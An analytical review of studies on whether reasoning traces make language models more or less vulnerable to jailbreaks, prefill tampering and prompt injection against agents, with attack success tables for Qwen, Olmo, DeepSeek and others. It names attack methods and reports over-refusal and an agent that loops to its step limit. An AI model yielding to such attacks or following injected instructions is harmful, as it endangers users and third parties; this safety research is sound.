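*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested the four smallest Qwen3 models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. It combined the requests with four published attacks designed to get past a model's refusals (GCG, ICA, AutoDAN and Virtual Context). The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench, with thinking off and then on.

| Attack | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
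|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.3% → 90.2% | 5.6% → 33.3% | 1.0% → 6.2% | 0.8% → 9.2% |
| ICA | 95.0% → 97.3% | 75.6% → 55.2% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 3.3% |
| AutoDAN | 82.9% → 97.1% | 91.9% → 98.1% | 49.2% → 70.8% | 22.9% → 40.2% |
| Virtual Context | 78.7% → 82.7% | 10.8% → 13.1% | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.4% → 2.1% |

Thinking raised the rate in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception, Qwen3-1.7B under ICA, is probably not a fluke, because the rate for the same combination also fell on HarmBench, from 62.5% to 55.5%.

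The HarmBench results are similar overall, but Yang's AutoDAN figures for HarmBench match the AdvBench figures almost to the decimal for all four models, even though the two sets contain different requests. This is most likely a copying mistake, so it is safer to count those figures once, which leaves 28 comparisons across the two sets. Thinking raised the rate in 25 of them, lowered it in two and made no difference in one.

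Yang counted a response as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful. On 1,440 hand-labelled responses, a unanimous verdict of harmful was almost never wrong. However, one of the worked examples in the judges' instructions treats a reasoning trace as part of the answer, so unsafe traces probably counted against thinking mode. This could account for some of the smaller gaps, such as the rise from 0.4% to 2.1%, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 17-point rise in Qwen3-8B under AutoDAN.

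Yang describes the study as covering nine models, but three of its comparisons do not involve a switch at all:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B against Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- DeepSeek's hosted reasoning model, based on R1, against its hosted chat model, based on V3

The two distilled models produced some of the most striking results in the study. GCG attacks on AdvBench succeeded 3.1% of the time against the Qwen2.5 model and 86.2% of the time against its distilled counterpart. For the Llama pair, the rates were 0.2% and 39.0%. Yang attributes the size of these gaps to the alignment training that the Instruct models had received, so the gaps are evidence about training and provide little evidence about the effect of a reasoning trace.

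Two of the hosted models, Alibaba's qwen-plus-latest and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash, do allow thinking to be switched on and off. Thinking raised the attack success rate in seven of eight tests of the Qwen model and five of eight tests of Doubao. This evidence is weaker, partly because the published percentages fit test sets of only about 120 prompts, so some of the differences amount to a single response. Yang also reused prompts that had already worked on the open models. If more of those came from thinking mode, where attacks succeeded more often, the selection may have favoured prompts that work on thinking models.

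*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test that avoids the problem of unsafe traces. The researchers gave three larger Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection of adversarial requests. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the final answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Gap |
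|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

With 2,000 prompts per setting, the margin of error on each gap is about 3 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The gap for the 14B model is barely larger than this margin, while the other two are clearly larger. The larger models were somewhat safer with thinking off, but the 32B model did no better than the 8B model with thinking on. Mao and colleagues suspect that a reasoning trace gives the model more opportunities to justify answering a request it has recognised as harmful.

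### A graded test with a different result

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the conflicting result in *SafeRBench*. They assembled 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity, and used them to compare Qwen3's two modes across its range of sizes. Thinking made the 0.6B model riskier. In the middle sizes, it led to more refusals and to answers that were less risky and harder to put into practice. At 235B, thinking made the answers riskier again.

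This test gets closer than the others to measuring how much harm an answer could do. GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 3, one for risk and one for how practicable it was. When 35 human annotators ranked pairs of answers, their rankings agreed with GPT-4o's about 99% of the time on risk and 97% on practicability.

The practicability score doesn't measure whether a plan is ethical, so a realistic plan for preventing a crime could score as highly as a realistic plan for committing one. A high practicability score is most worrying when the risk score is also high, as with the 235B model. In thinking mode, with both scores rescaled to 0–100, that model averaged 21 for risk and 51 for practicability, while Qwen3-32B averaged 4 and 14.

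Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal at 235B parameters to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model assumes that a harmful request has a legitimate purpose and answers it well. This is plausible, but they tested only one model that large, so something particular to its training could have caused the reversal instead.

### Why the Qwen3 studies disagree

The three studies so far and Li and colleagues' SorryBench results from the previous section cover the same model family but differ in almost everything else.

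| Study | Qwen3 models | Harmful requests | What the judge scored | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 0.6B to 8B | 920, under four attacks | Response, probably including the trace, as harmful or safe | Less safe in nearly every test |
| Mao and colleagues | 8B, 14B, 32B | 2,000 adversarial prompts | Final answer, as harmful or safe | Less safe at all three sizes |
| Li and colleagues | 8B, 32B, 30B-A3B | 9,236, many of them disguised | Trace and answer separately, as safe or unsafe | Less safe in all three models |
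| Gao and colleagues | 0.6B to 235B | 1,128, balanced by severity | Final answer, graded for risk and practicability | Less safe at 0.6B and 235B, safer in between |

The choice of prompts and judge changed Qwen3-8B's measured rate of unsafe responses far more than turning thinking on or off did. With thinking off, the model gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of the prompts used by Mao and colleagues, 8.8% of those used by Li and colleagues, and between 0.2% and 22.9% of Yang's AdvBench requests, depending on the attack.

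The studies probably disagree mainly because their prompts differ. In the three that found thinking harmful, many or all of the requests were adversarial. The requests in SafeRBench vary in how serious the harm is, rather than in how cleverly it is disguised. Thinking could well help a mid-sized Qwen3 model refuse a plainly harmful request while also making it more likely to go along with an elaborate cover story, since the model can use its reasoning trace to consider the harm or to work through the story and accept its premises.

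One finding counts against this explanation. Li and colleagues found that thinking also tended to make models less safe on AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench, where the requests are mostly plain, even without an added attack. But their rates include unsafe traces that end in a refusal, so these results may reflect unsafe traces more than unsafe answers.

The scoring method could also change whether thinking appears to make a model safer or less safe. If thinking made a model give harmful answers more often, but much milder ones, a judge that only separates harmful from safe would rate it less safe, while a test that grades severity could rate it safer.

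The refusal rates in SafeRBench are less reliable than its risk scores, because Gao and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases. In thinking mode, 46% of Qwen3-32B's responses contained no such phrase, yet the average risk of its answers was very low. Many of those responses must have steered the user towards something harmless without formally refusing. Yang found a related problem with using keyword searches to detect harmful responses, as only about 60% of the responses they flagged were harmful.

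Chance also affects these results. In a separate experiment by Mao and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 35.2% of a random sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts. In the switching test, it gave harmful answers to 41.5% of 2,000 prompts with thinking on. These two samples from the same collection differed by about 6 points, which is as large as the whole effect of switching thinking on in Qwen3-8B.

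Running both modes on plain and disguised versions of the same requests, then having each judge assess the same answers, would settle the question. None of the four studies did this.

### Other model families

Li and colleagues ran ten switchable models on the same prompts with the same judge, so differences in method cannot explain why their results vary between model families. On the two test sets that include jailbreak techniques, SorryBench and StrongREJECT, thinking made both GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.5-Air and Seed-OSS-36B safer, but made the Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B less safe. Adding text to the user's prompt that imitated a model's reasoning raised attack success rates slightly but barely changed this pattern.

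When the attacker could tamper with the start of the model's own response, thinking made most of the switchable models safer, including Qwen3 models that it had made less safe under ordinary jailbreaks. This attack is much stronger than those jailbreaks. Averaged over all 32 models in the study, its strongest version raised the attack success rate by 41.4 points without thinking and by 34.6 points with it.

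The likely reason is that a thinking model can still recover from a harmful opening before it reaches its answer. The SorryBench results for nine models in thinking mode support this. Under the strongest tampering, 32.5% of their responses had an unsafe trace or answer, but only 16.6% had an unsafe answer. In nearly half of the unsafe responses, the model wrote something unsafe in its trace but still gave a safe answer, which protects people mainly when the trace is hidden.

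These results do not fit one explanation for why the literature conflicts. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies finding reasoning harmful often use attacks aimed at reasoning, while studies finding it helpful use more general attacks. But thinking made Qwen3 more vulnerable to nearly all of Yang's four attacks, which are general ones from 2023 and 2024. It made most models less vulnerable to the tampering attacks used by Li and colleagues, which imitate reasoning. Whether an attack targets reasoning may matter less than what it leaves the model free to do.

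### Agents that act on a user's behalf

An agent uses tools to carry out a task, so it can do harm directly as well as describe how to do it. AgentHarm, a set of simulated tasks, measures how much of a harmful, multi-step task an agent completes when asked. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart that needs similar skills.

*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentHarm on Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the model refused 51.1% of the 176 harmful tasks and averaged 24.6 out of 100 across all 176. On the harmless tasks, its score rose from 68.6 with thinking off to 73.7 with thinking on, so thinking made it a somewhat better agent.

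That gain in ability reduces safety unless refusals also rise. Assuming refused tasks score zero, Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 50 on the harmful tasks it attempted. If thinking improved those attempts by 7%, as it did the harmless ones, the refusal rate would have to rise from 51.1% to about 54.5% to keep the total harm the same. The actual improvement on harmful tasks could be larger or smaller. Lasnier and colleagues also raised the token limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 when they turned thinking on, which may account for some of the gain.

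The researchers mainly studied whether changing a model's internal activations could make it more or less trusting of its user. Making Qwen3.5-9B more trusting raised its harmful score and reduced its refusals even with thinking on, although the researchers did not alter its activations while it wrote its trace. At least in this model, thinking did not cancel out the effect of this change.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of harm, in which nobody asks for anything dangerous. In one example, a colleague emails to request a spa session for a client called Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Mei Lin's record, on another page, shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, so an agent has to put the two facts together before it confirms the booking.

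The test has 600 scenarios of this kind, each with a harmless version that differs in one detail, such as a hot tub at 32 °C. A server log records whether the agent made the harmful booking, so the scoring doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Zhou and colleagues ran each of four models with thinking off and with thinking at high effort.

| Model | Harmful actions, thinking off | Harmful actions, thinking on | Gap |
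|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 40.4% | −35.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% | 47.3% | −44.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% | 51.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1017 build | 70.9% | 17.5% | −53.4 |

Turning thinking on reduced harmful actions by 26 to 53 percentage points across the four models. General caution cannot explain this drop. The open-weight and flagship models in the study, including these four, completed between 91.8% and 99.6% of the harmless versions with thinking on or off, so thinking can have reduced their completion of harmless versions by at most 7.8 points.

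Thinking probably helps so much here because the agent has to remember a fact, compare it with another and draw a conclusion, which is the kind of reasoning that traces are good for. When Zhou and colleagues stated the danger in a single sentence of the user's instructions, harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for these general-purpose models, so the models usually avoided the harm once it was pointed out. But in more than 80% of the harmful runs by the 1017 build with thinking on, the model wrote down the conflict in its trace and still confirmed the booking.

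More thinking can also look safer than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose thinking can't be switched off, took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low effort and in 0.2% at high effort. But in 93% of the harmful scenarios at high effort, it looped until it reached the step limit, so it avoided most of the harm by not finishing the task.

Thinking has the opposite effect when someone hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that agents running on Alibaba's Qwen-Flash followed such instructions more often with thinking on in seven of eight comparisons. In one set of banking tasks, the rate rose from 33% to 66%.

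### How far the effect depends on the model family

For disguised harmful requests, the effect of thinking seems to depend heavily on the model family. Thinking made Qwen3 less safe in three studies that used different prompts and judges, which is strong consistency for this area. It made other families safer when they were tested with the same prompts and judge as Qwen3.

However, the evidence that thinking helps on such requests is weaker than the list of model families suggests. The GPT-OSS result depends on an improvised non-thinking mode, and the Seed-OSS prompts differed between the two modes. In the study by Li and colleagues, only GLM-4.5-Air showed a clear benefit in a clean comparison of the two modes.

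For other kinds of harm, the effect of thinking is much harder to predict from the model family. Thinking made Qwen3 more likely to comply with a jailbreak, made Qwen-Flash more likely to follow injected instructions and made Qwen3.8 much less likely to book a dangerous spa session. These models come from different generations, so changes in Alibaba's training may explain some of the differences. But even within Qwen3, tests by Li and colleagues found that thinking made the model less safe under ordinary jailbreaks and safer when the attacker had tampered with its response.

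Even for one model and one attack, the effect of thinking can depend on how the trace begins. Yang tested a defence that starts the trace with a commitment to check whether the request is safe and refuse if it isn't. Without the defence, Qwen3-8B complied with 22.9% of AdvBench requests under the AutoDAN attack with thinking off, and 40.2% with thinking on. With the defence, it complied with none. At least one of the explicit safety-check phrases Yang searched for appeared in 69% of the Qwen3 traces with the defence and in none without it. This fits the finding in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) that the first part of a trace largely determines whether the model will refuse.

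So Qwen3-8B could refuse these requests after thinking about them, but its reasoning traces did not usually start in a way that led to refusal. That makes its poor performance under attack look more like a result of its training than an unavoidable effect of reasoning. On the 0.6B model, however, the defence only reduced AutoDAN's success rate on AdvBench from 97.1% to 97.0%. Yang also tested only harmful requests, so the larger model may have become safer by refusing more requests of every kind.

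## What do separately trained siblings show?

In the best-documented pair of siblings, the difference in training seems to matter more than the reasoning trace. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think refused 39% of a set of disguised harmful requests, while its Instruct sibling refused 69%. At 32 billion parameters, Think at first refused far fewer of these requests than Instruct, but after more of the same reinforcement learning it refused more. It wrote a reasoning trace both before and after the extra training, so thinking alone cannot explain either result.

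### The training behind Olmo 3 Think and Instruct

The two Olmo models are unusually closely related. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces to produce the earliest Think checkpoint, then trained Instruct from that checkpoint instead of from the base model. A second round of fine-tuning, on about 2.2 million direct answers, stopped the model from producing traces. They started from the Think checkpoint because doing so made Instruct better. An intermediate 7B version averaged 47.8 on ten ability tests with the thinking stage and 44.5 without it.

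Instruct has therefore had the same early reasoning training as Think, so any gap between the finished models must come from their later training or from the reasoning trace.

The safety examples for both models came from the same three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, but Instruct received more of them.

| Stage | Safety prompts for Think | Safety prompts for Instruct |
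|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89,642 of 2.27 million (4.0%) | 110,295 of 2.15 million (5.1%), on top of Think's |
| Preference optimisation | 11,881 of 200,000 (5.9%) | 26,671 of 259,922 (10.3%) |
| Reinforcement learning | No safety category | No safety category |

(The fine-tuning figures for Think are for the 7B model. The 32B set is slightly smaller.)

These percentages probably understate the difference. Think's fine-tuning data contain 45.4 billion tokens and Instruct's contain 3.4 billion. The number of examples is similar, but many of Think's include very long traces. If the safety traces are shorter than the mathematics traces, as seems likely, safety makes up less than 4% of the text Think learned from.

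The quality of the safety examples may differ too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and answers for Think's safety prompts. The filters that Ettinger and colleagues list for these examples check for problems such as unfinished traces and repetition, and removed fewer than 1% of the WildJailbreak examples. None of them checks whether R1 refused, so where R1 complied with a harmful request, Think may have learned to comply too.

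The preference stage has a similar weakness. For each of Think's prompts, the team took one response from Qwen3-32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and trained the model to prefer the larger model's response. This works well for mathematics, where the larger model is usually right, but on a harmful request the larger model's response may be a more competent harmful answer. Qwen3-32B refuses only 12.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak test prompts with thinking on, as the team used it for Think, and 25.7% with thinking off, as they used it for Instruct. Instruct's preference data also included pairs that GPT-4.1 judged.

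### Safety scores at each stage

Ettinger and colleagues ran the same safety tests after each stage of training. In their tables, a higher score means safer, the reverse of an attack success rate. They used the same sampling settings for every model, averaged three runs, and removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so unsafe traces do not lower Think's score.

The version of HarmBench used here has 320 harmful requests, Do Anything Now has 300 role-play jailbreaks, and WildJailbreak has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless ones written in the same style. The first table covers the 7B models.

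| Test | Think, fine-tuned | Think, after preferences | Think, final | Instruct, fine-tuned | Instruct, after preferences | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe responses | 67.8 | 72.7 | 75.4 | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Do Anything Now, refused | 19.3 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful refused | 23.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless answered | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
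| XSTest, handled correctly | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Team's safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The 32B Think model has an extra column, because the team released it twice, as 3.0 and 3.1.

| Test | Think, fine-tuned | Think, after preferences | Think 3.0 | Think 3.1 | Instruct, fine-tuned | Instruct, after preferences | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
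| HarmBench, safe responses | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| Do Anything Now, refused | 16.7 | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful refused | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless answered | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| XSTest, handled correctly | 93.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
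| Team's safety average | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Most of the gap arises during Instruct's own fine-tuning, which raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 23.4% to 80.9%. The model both received new examples and stopped writing traces at this stage, so the increase reflects the two changes together. The over-refusal rate also rose, from 0.9% to 11.9%.

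After that, the siblings moved closer together. Preference optimisation made Instruct answer more harmless prompts, but also more harmful ones. At 32B, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, as you would expect if it was learning from Qwen3-32B's fairly compliant responses. Think became safer on most tests between fine-tuning and its final version.

Part of the gap could come from the scoring. On WildJailbreak and Do Anything Now, a classifier checks whether the model refused, so a reply that steers the user towards something harmless without refusing counts as a failure. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often seems to reply like this in thinking mode. On HarmBench, the classifier instead checks whether the response is harmful. Instruct still leads there by 19.5 points at 7B, so the scoring cannot explain the whole gap.

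On XSTest, which mixes plainly harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the final 7B models differ by only 2.3 points and the 32B models by 1.3. The siblings judge ordinary requests about equally well, and Think is weaker mostly on disguised harmful ones.

The tables contain little about how much a harmful answer would help someone cause harm. The closest measure is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At 7B, Think answers 57.3% of questions correctly and Instruct 54.5%. At 32B, Think 3.1 scores 67.3% and Instruct 66.5%. With 734 questions, neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, and choosing the right option doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out a harmful plan.

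### Which sibling has better judgment

WildJailbreak has both harmful and harmless prompts in the same adversarial style, which makes it a good basis for d′, the measure of how well a model separates the two regardless of how readily it refuses. For the 7B Think model, the refusal rates are 39.0% on harmful prompts and 1.2% on harmless ones:

d′ = z(0.390) − z(0.012) = −0.28 − (−2.26) = 1.98

For the 7B Instruct model:

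d′ = z(0.691) − z(0.020) = 0.50 − (−2.05) = 2.55

The same calculation works for the other models that Ettinger and colleagues tested.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 39.0% | 1.2% | 1.98 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 69.1% | 2.0% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 25.6% | 0.3% | 2.09 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 71.7% | 7.7% | 2.00 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 60.5% | 1.2% | 2.52 |
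| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 12.3% | 0.3% | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 21.2% | 0.7% | 1.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 37.4% | 2.7% | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.0% | 6.0% | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 40.2% | 1.3% | 1.98 |
| K2-V2-70B Instruct | 99.6% | 94.3% | 1.07 |

The last row shows why refusals alone are misleading. K2-V2, an open model from the LLM360 project, has the highest safety average (88.5) of the eight columns in Ettinger and colleagues' table of 32B Think models and their competitors. But it also refuses 94.3% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and its d′ is the lowest in the table above.

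Instruct distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts better than Think at both sizes, by about half a unit of d′. At 7B, Instruct's refusal rate is 30 percentage points higher than Think's on harmful prompts, but it refuses only about two more of the 250 harmless ones. At 32B, Instruct refuses 60.5% of harmful prompts, while a model with Think 3.1's d′ would refuse about 40% if it refused harmless prompts at the same rate as Instruct.

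These differences are less certain than two decimal places imply. A 1.2% refusal rate on harmless prompts is three refusals out of 250, and when the rate is that low, a few refusals can change d′ a lot. If the prompts are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between two siblings is roughly 0.5, about as large as the differences themselves. The two model sizes agree, which makes a real difference more likely, although both were tested on the same 250 prompts. This test and much of the Olmo models' safety training data came from the same collection, so their d′ may be higher here than on unfamiliar attacks.

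The intermediate checkpoints show where the 7B Instruct model got its advantage. Right after fine-tuning, its d′ was 2.05, close to the finished Think model's 1.98, but it refused twice as many harmful prompts, so the difference was mainly that Instruct was more cautious. Preference optimisation then raised its d′ to 2.40, mostly by cutting refusals of harmless prompts from 11.9% to 3.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 2.55. Over the same three stages, Think's d′ went from 1.64 to 1.57 to 1.98.

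### What changed between Olmo 3.0 and 3.1

Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, the 32B Think model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. Its refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from fewer than 1 in 250 to about 19 in 250. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, barely changed, from 2.09 to 2.00, so almost all of the change was in how readily it refused.

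The small fall in d′ is not evidence of a real change, because it depends on very few refusals. A refusal rate of 0.3% over three runs is about two refusals in 750 responses. With one refusal instead of two, the d′ of version 3.0 would be about 2.35, and with four it would be about 1.90. The rise in over-refusal, however, is too large to be chance.

The team continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, with more passes over the same prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. They did not add safety data or change the method. They report gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and describe most other benchmarks as largely unchanged, but the safety average in the same table rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

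It is hard to say why training without a safety category had this effect, but the chat prompts are the most plausible cause. About a third of them come from Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute collection that also supplied the safety prompts for fine-tuning. Some may therefore be requests where the reference answer is a refusal, and a language model that scores replies against the reference would reward refusing. Repeating those prompts for another 1,550 steps could have made the trained model much more likely to refuse. This is only a guess, but someone should be able to check it using the released data and training logs.

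Two fair comparisons of siblings from the same developer can give opposite results. Think 3.0's refusal rate on the harmful prompts was 35 points lower than the 32B Instruct model's, while Think 3.1's was 11 points higher. The only difference between the two comparisons is how long one training run lasted.

A model with a different architecture could show how general the gap between thinking and direct-answer versions is. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to a 7B model that replaces three quarters of the usual attention layers with recurrent ones. If that model showed the same gap, the recipe would be the likely cause.

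### The Qwen models on the same tests

Qwen3 can switch thinking on and off, so its results give an idea of how much a trace alone can change scores on these tests. Turning thinking on in Qwen3-8B lowered its refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 21.2% to 12.3%, and of the role-play jailbreaks from 81.2% to 53.1%, but barely changed its HarmBench score. In Qwen3-32B, refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 25.7% to 12.6%, and the HarmBench score fell by 10 points. Mao and colleagues found a change in the same direction with a different sample of WildJailbreak prompts and a different judge.

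Qwen3-8B's d′ hardly changed, from 1.66 with thinking off to 1.59 with it on. Thinking seems to have made the model more willing to comply without making it noticeably worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The larger model's result is inconclusive because it refused none of the harmless prompts with thinking on, so its d′ depends on how the usual correction is applied. It is about 1.7 if the correction treats the test as 250 responses, or 2.1 if it treats the three runs as 750, compared with 1.8 with thinking off.

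The 9-point drop in Qwen3-8B is also much smaller than the 30-point gap between the 7B Olmo siblings. If thinking had the same effect on Olmo, it would account for less than a third of that gap, and training would account for the rest. This estimate is rough at best because the effect of thinking varies so much between model families.

Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images as well as text, offers a check with real siblings, since Alibaba released separate Thinking and Instruct versions. The results point both ways:

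- At 8B, the Thinking model has the higher safety average, 82.9 against 77.7. Nearly all of the difference comes from the role-play jailbreaks, of which it refused 83.0% and Instruct 53.8%. Without that test the averages are 82.9 and 82.5.
- At 32B, the Instruct model has the higher average, 85.8 against 82.7. The Thinking model refuses more of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, but it also refuses 6.0% of the harmless ones, against 1.3% for Instruct, and its d′ is half a unit lower.

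Instruct's better judgment in Olmo 3 therefore does not hold for siblings in general. The 8B pair shows no clear difference, and the 32B difference again depends on a few harmless prompts.

### Siblings from Mistral and Alibaba

Li and colleagues tested three more sibling pairs. In Mistral's Ministral 3, the Instruct model was consistently safer than the Reasoning model, even when the attacker tampered with the start of the response, where thinking helped most switchable models. None of the other twelve families they tested showed this pattern.

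The two Qwen pairs, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, behaved more like the switchable Qwen3 models. Their Thinking versions were less safe than their Instruct siblings without an added attack, but safer when the attacker tampered with the response.

Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking is among the three safest of the 32 open models in the study's overall ranking, well ahead of its Instruct sibling. But Li and colleagues ranked each model by its worst result across the attacks on each test set. That was usually the result under tampering, where someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer, so the ranking mostly measures how well a model recovers from this. Most users of a hosted chat service cannot tamper with answers this way, so the ordinary results, which favour the Instruct sibling, are more relevant to them.

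The same study gives a clearer sign of how much post-training matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B from April 2025 and the Thinking-2507 version from July have the same architecture and size, and both reason before answering. Li and colleagues tested both on SorryBench, using the stronger version of the attack that adds imitation reasoning to the user's prompt. The April model gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the prompts and the July model to 1.6%. Under the stronger form of tampering, the rates were 13.7% and 8.4%. The developer's three months of further work thus lowered the unsafe-answer rate by 8.6 points in the first test and 5.3 in the second, while switching thinking on in the April model had raised it by only 2.8 points in the test without an added attack.

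### What training on another model's traces does

Distilled models show the effect of training more directly than siblings do. Li and colleagues compared five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with what they took to be the starting models. They found a general loss of safety, whether or not the distilled model wrote a trace. This is good evidence that the training caused the loss, because if the trace were responsible, skipping it should have restored safety.

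The worst case was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With imitation reasoning added to the prompt, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 7.9%, and the distilled model's was 58.6%. DeepSeek built its 70B distillation on Llama 3.3, a later release, so this is not an exact before-and-after comparison. But the difference between Llama versions is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap, and Yang found similar damage in the 8B Llama distillation.

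Distillation did not always reduce safety. When both models reasoned and the attacker added text to the prompt, the version of Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces gave unsafe answers to 7.5% of SorryBench prompts, compared with 12.6% for the original. Under tampering it was less safe than the original, at 22.5% compared with 17.8%. Two other starting models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, were base models that had never been trained as assistants, so they had much less safety training for distillation to undo. This may be why the damage was most obvious in Llama, which had received full safety training.

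Ettinger and colleagues' tables include an even starker example, OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning on OpenThoughts3, a collection of traces about mathematics, code and science. It refused 0.3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 0.8% of the harmless ones, so it showed no sign of telling them apart. Its HarmBench score was 26.7. The Olmo team took about 40% of Think's fine-tuning examples from the same collection, made safety examples 4% of the total, and got a HarmBench score of 67.8 at the same stage. The two models have different base models and many other differences in their data, but the size of the gap suggests that even a small share of safety examples makes a large difference to a thinking model, and that skill at reasoning does not produce refusals without them.

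### A comparison with badly matched pairs

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They ran 35 automated attacks in seven categories on three reasoning models and three non-reasoning counterparts. On average, the attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the non-reasoning models.

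That average depends on how many attacks fall in each category. Role-play jailbreaks account for 17 of the 35 attacks, while two other categories have only one each. Weighting the seven categories equally reverses the order, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Neither average supports a claim that one group is safer.

The results for individual categories vary much more. The table gives attack success rates for the non-reasoning model and then the reasoning model.

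| Attack category | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.0% → 47.4% | 0.0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0.0% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 26.0% → 26.2% | 26.1% → 31.3% | 59.6% → 65.9% |
| Prompt injection | 52.0% → 52.6% | 68.1% → 54.1% | 82.0% → 68.0% |
| Terminal control codes | 59.2% → 55.2% | 55.4% → 62.1% | 33.7% → 42.3% |
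| Malware requests | 89.5% → 64.2% | 88.6% → 61.7% | 75.1% → 70.6% |
| Malicious web scripts | 37.2% → 0.0% | 13.3% → 10.0% | 50.0% → 1.1% |

In the first two rows, the reasoning model is far more vulnerable than its sibling in the DeepSeek and Qwen families but less vulnerable in the Llama family. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the Llama reasoning model has some defence that the others lack. However, the samples are small, and the Llama difference could easily be chance. All the percentages in the first row fit 27 attempts per model, which would mean 13 attacks succeeded against the non-reasoning Llama model and 7 against the reasoning one. The DeepSeek difference would be hard to attribute to chance, with 1 success against the non-reasoning model and 22 against the reasoning one.

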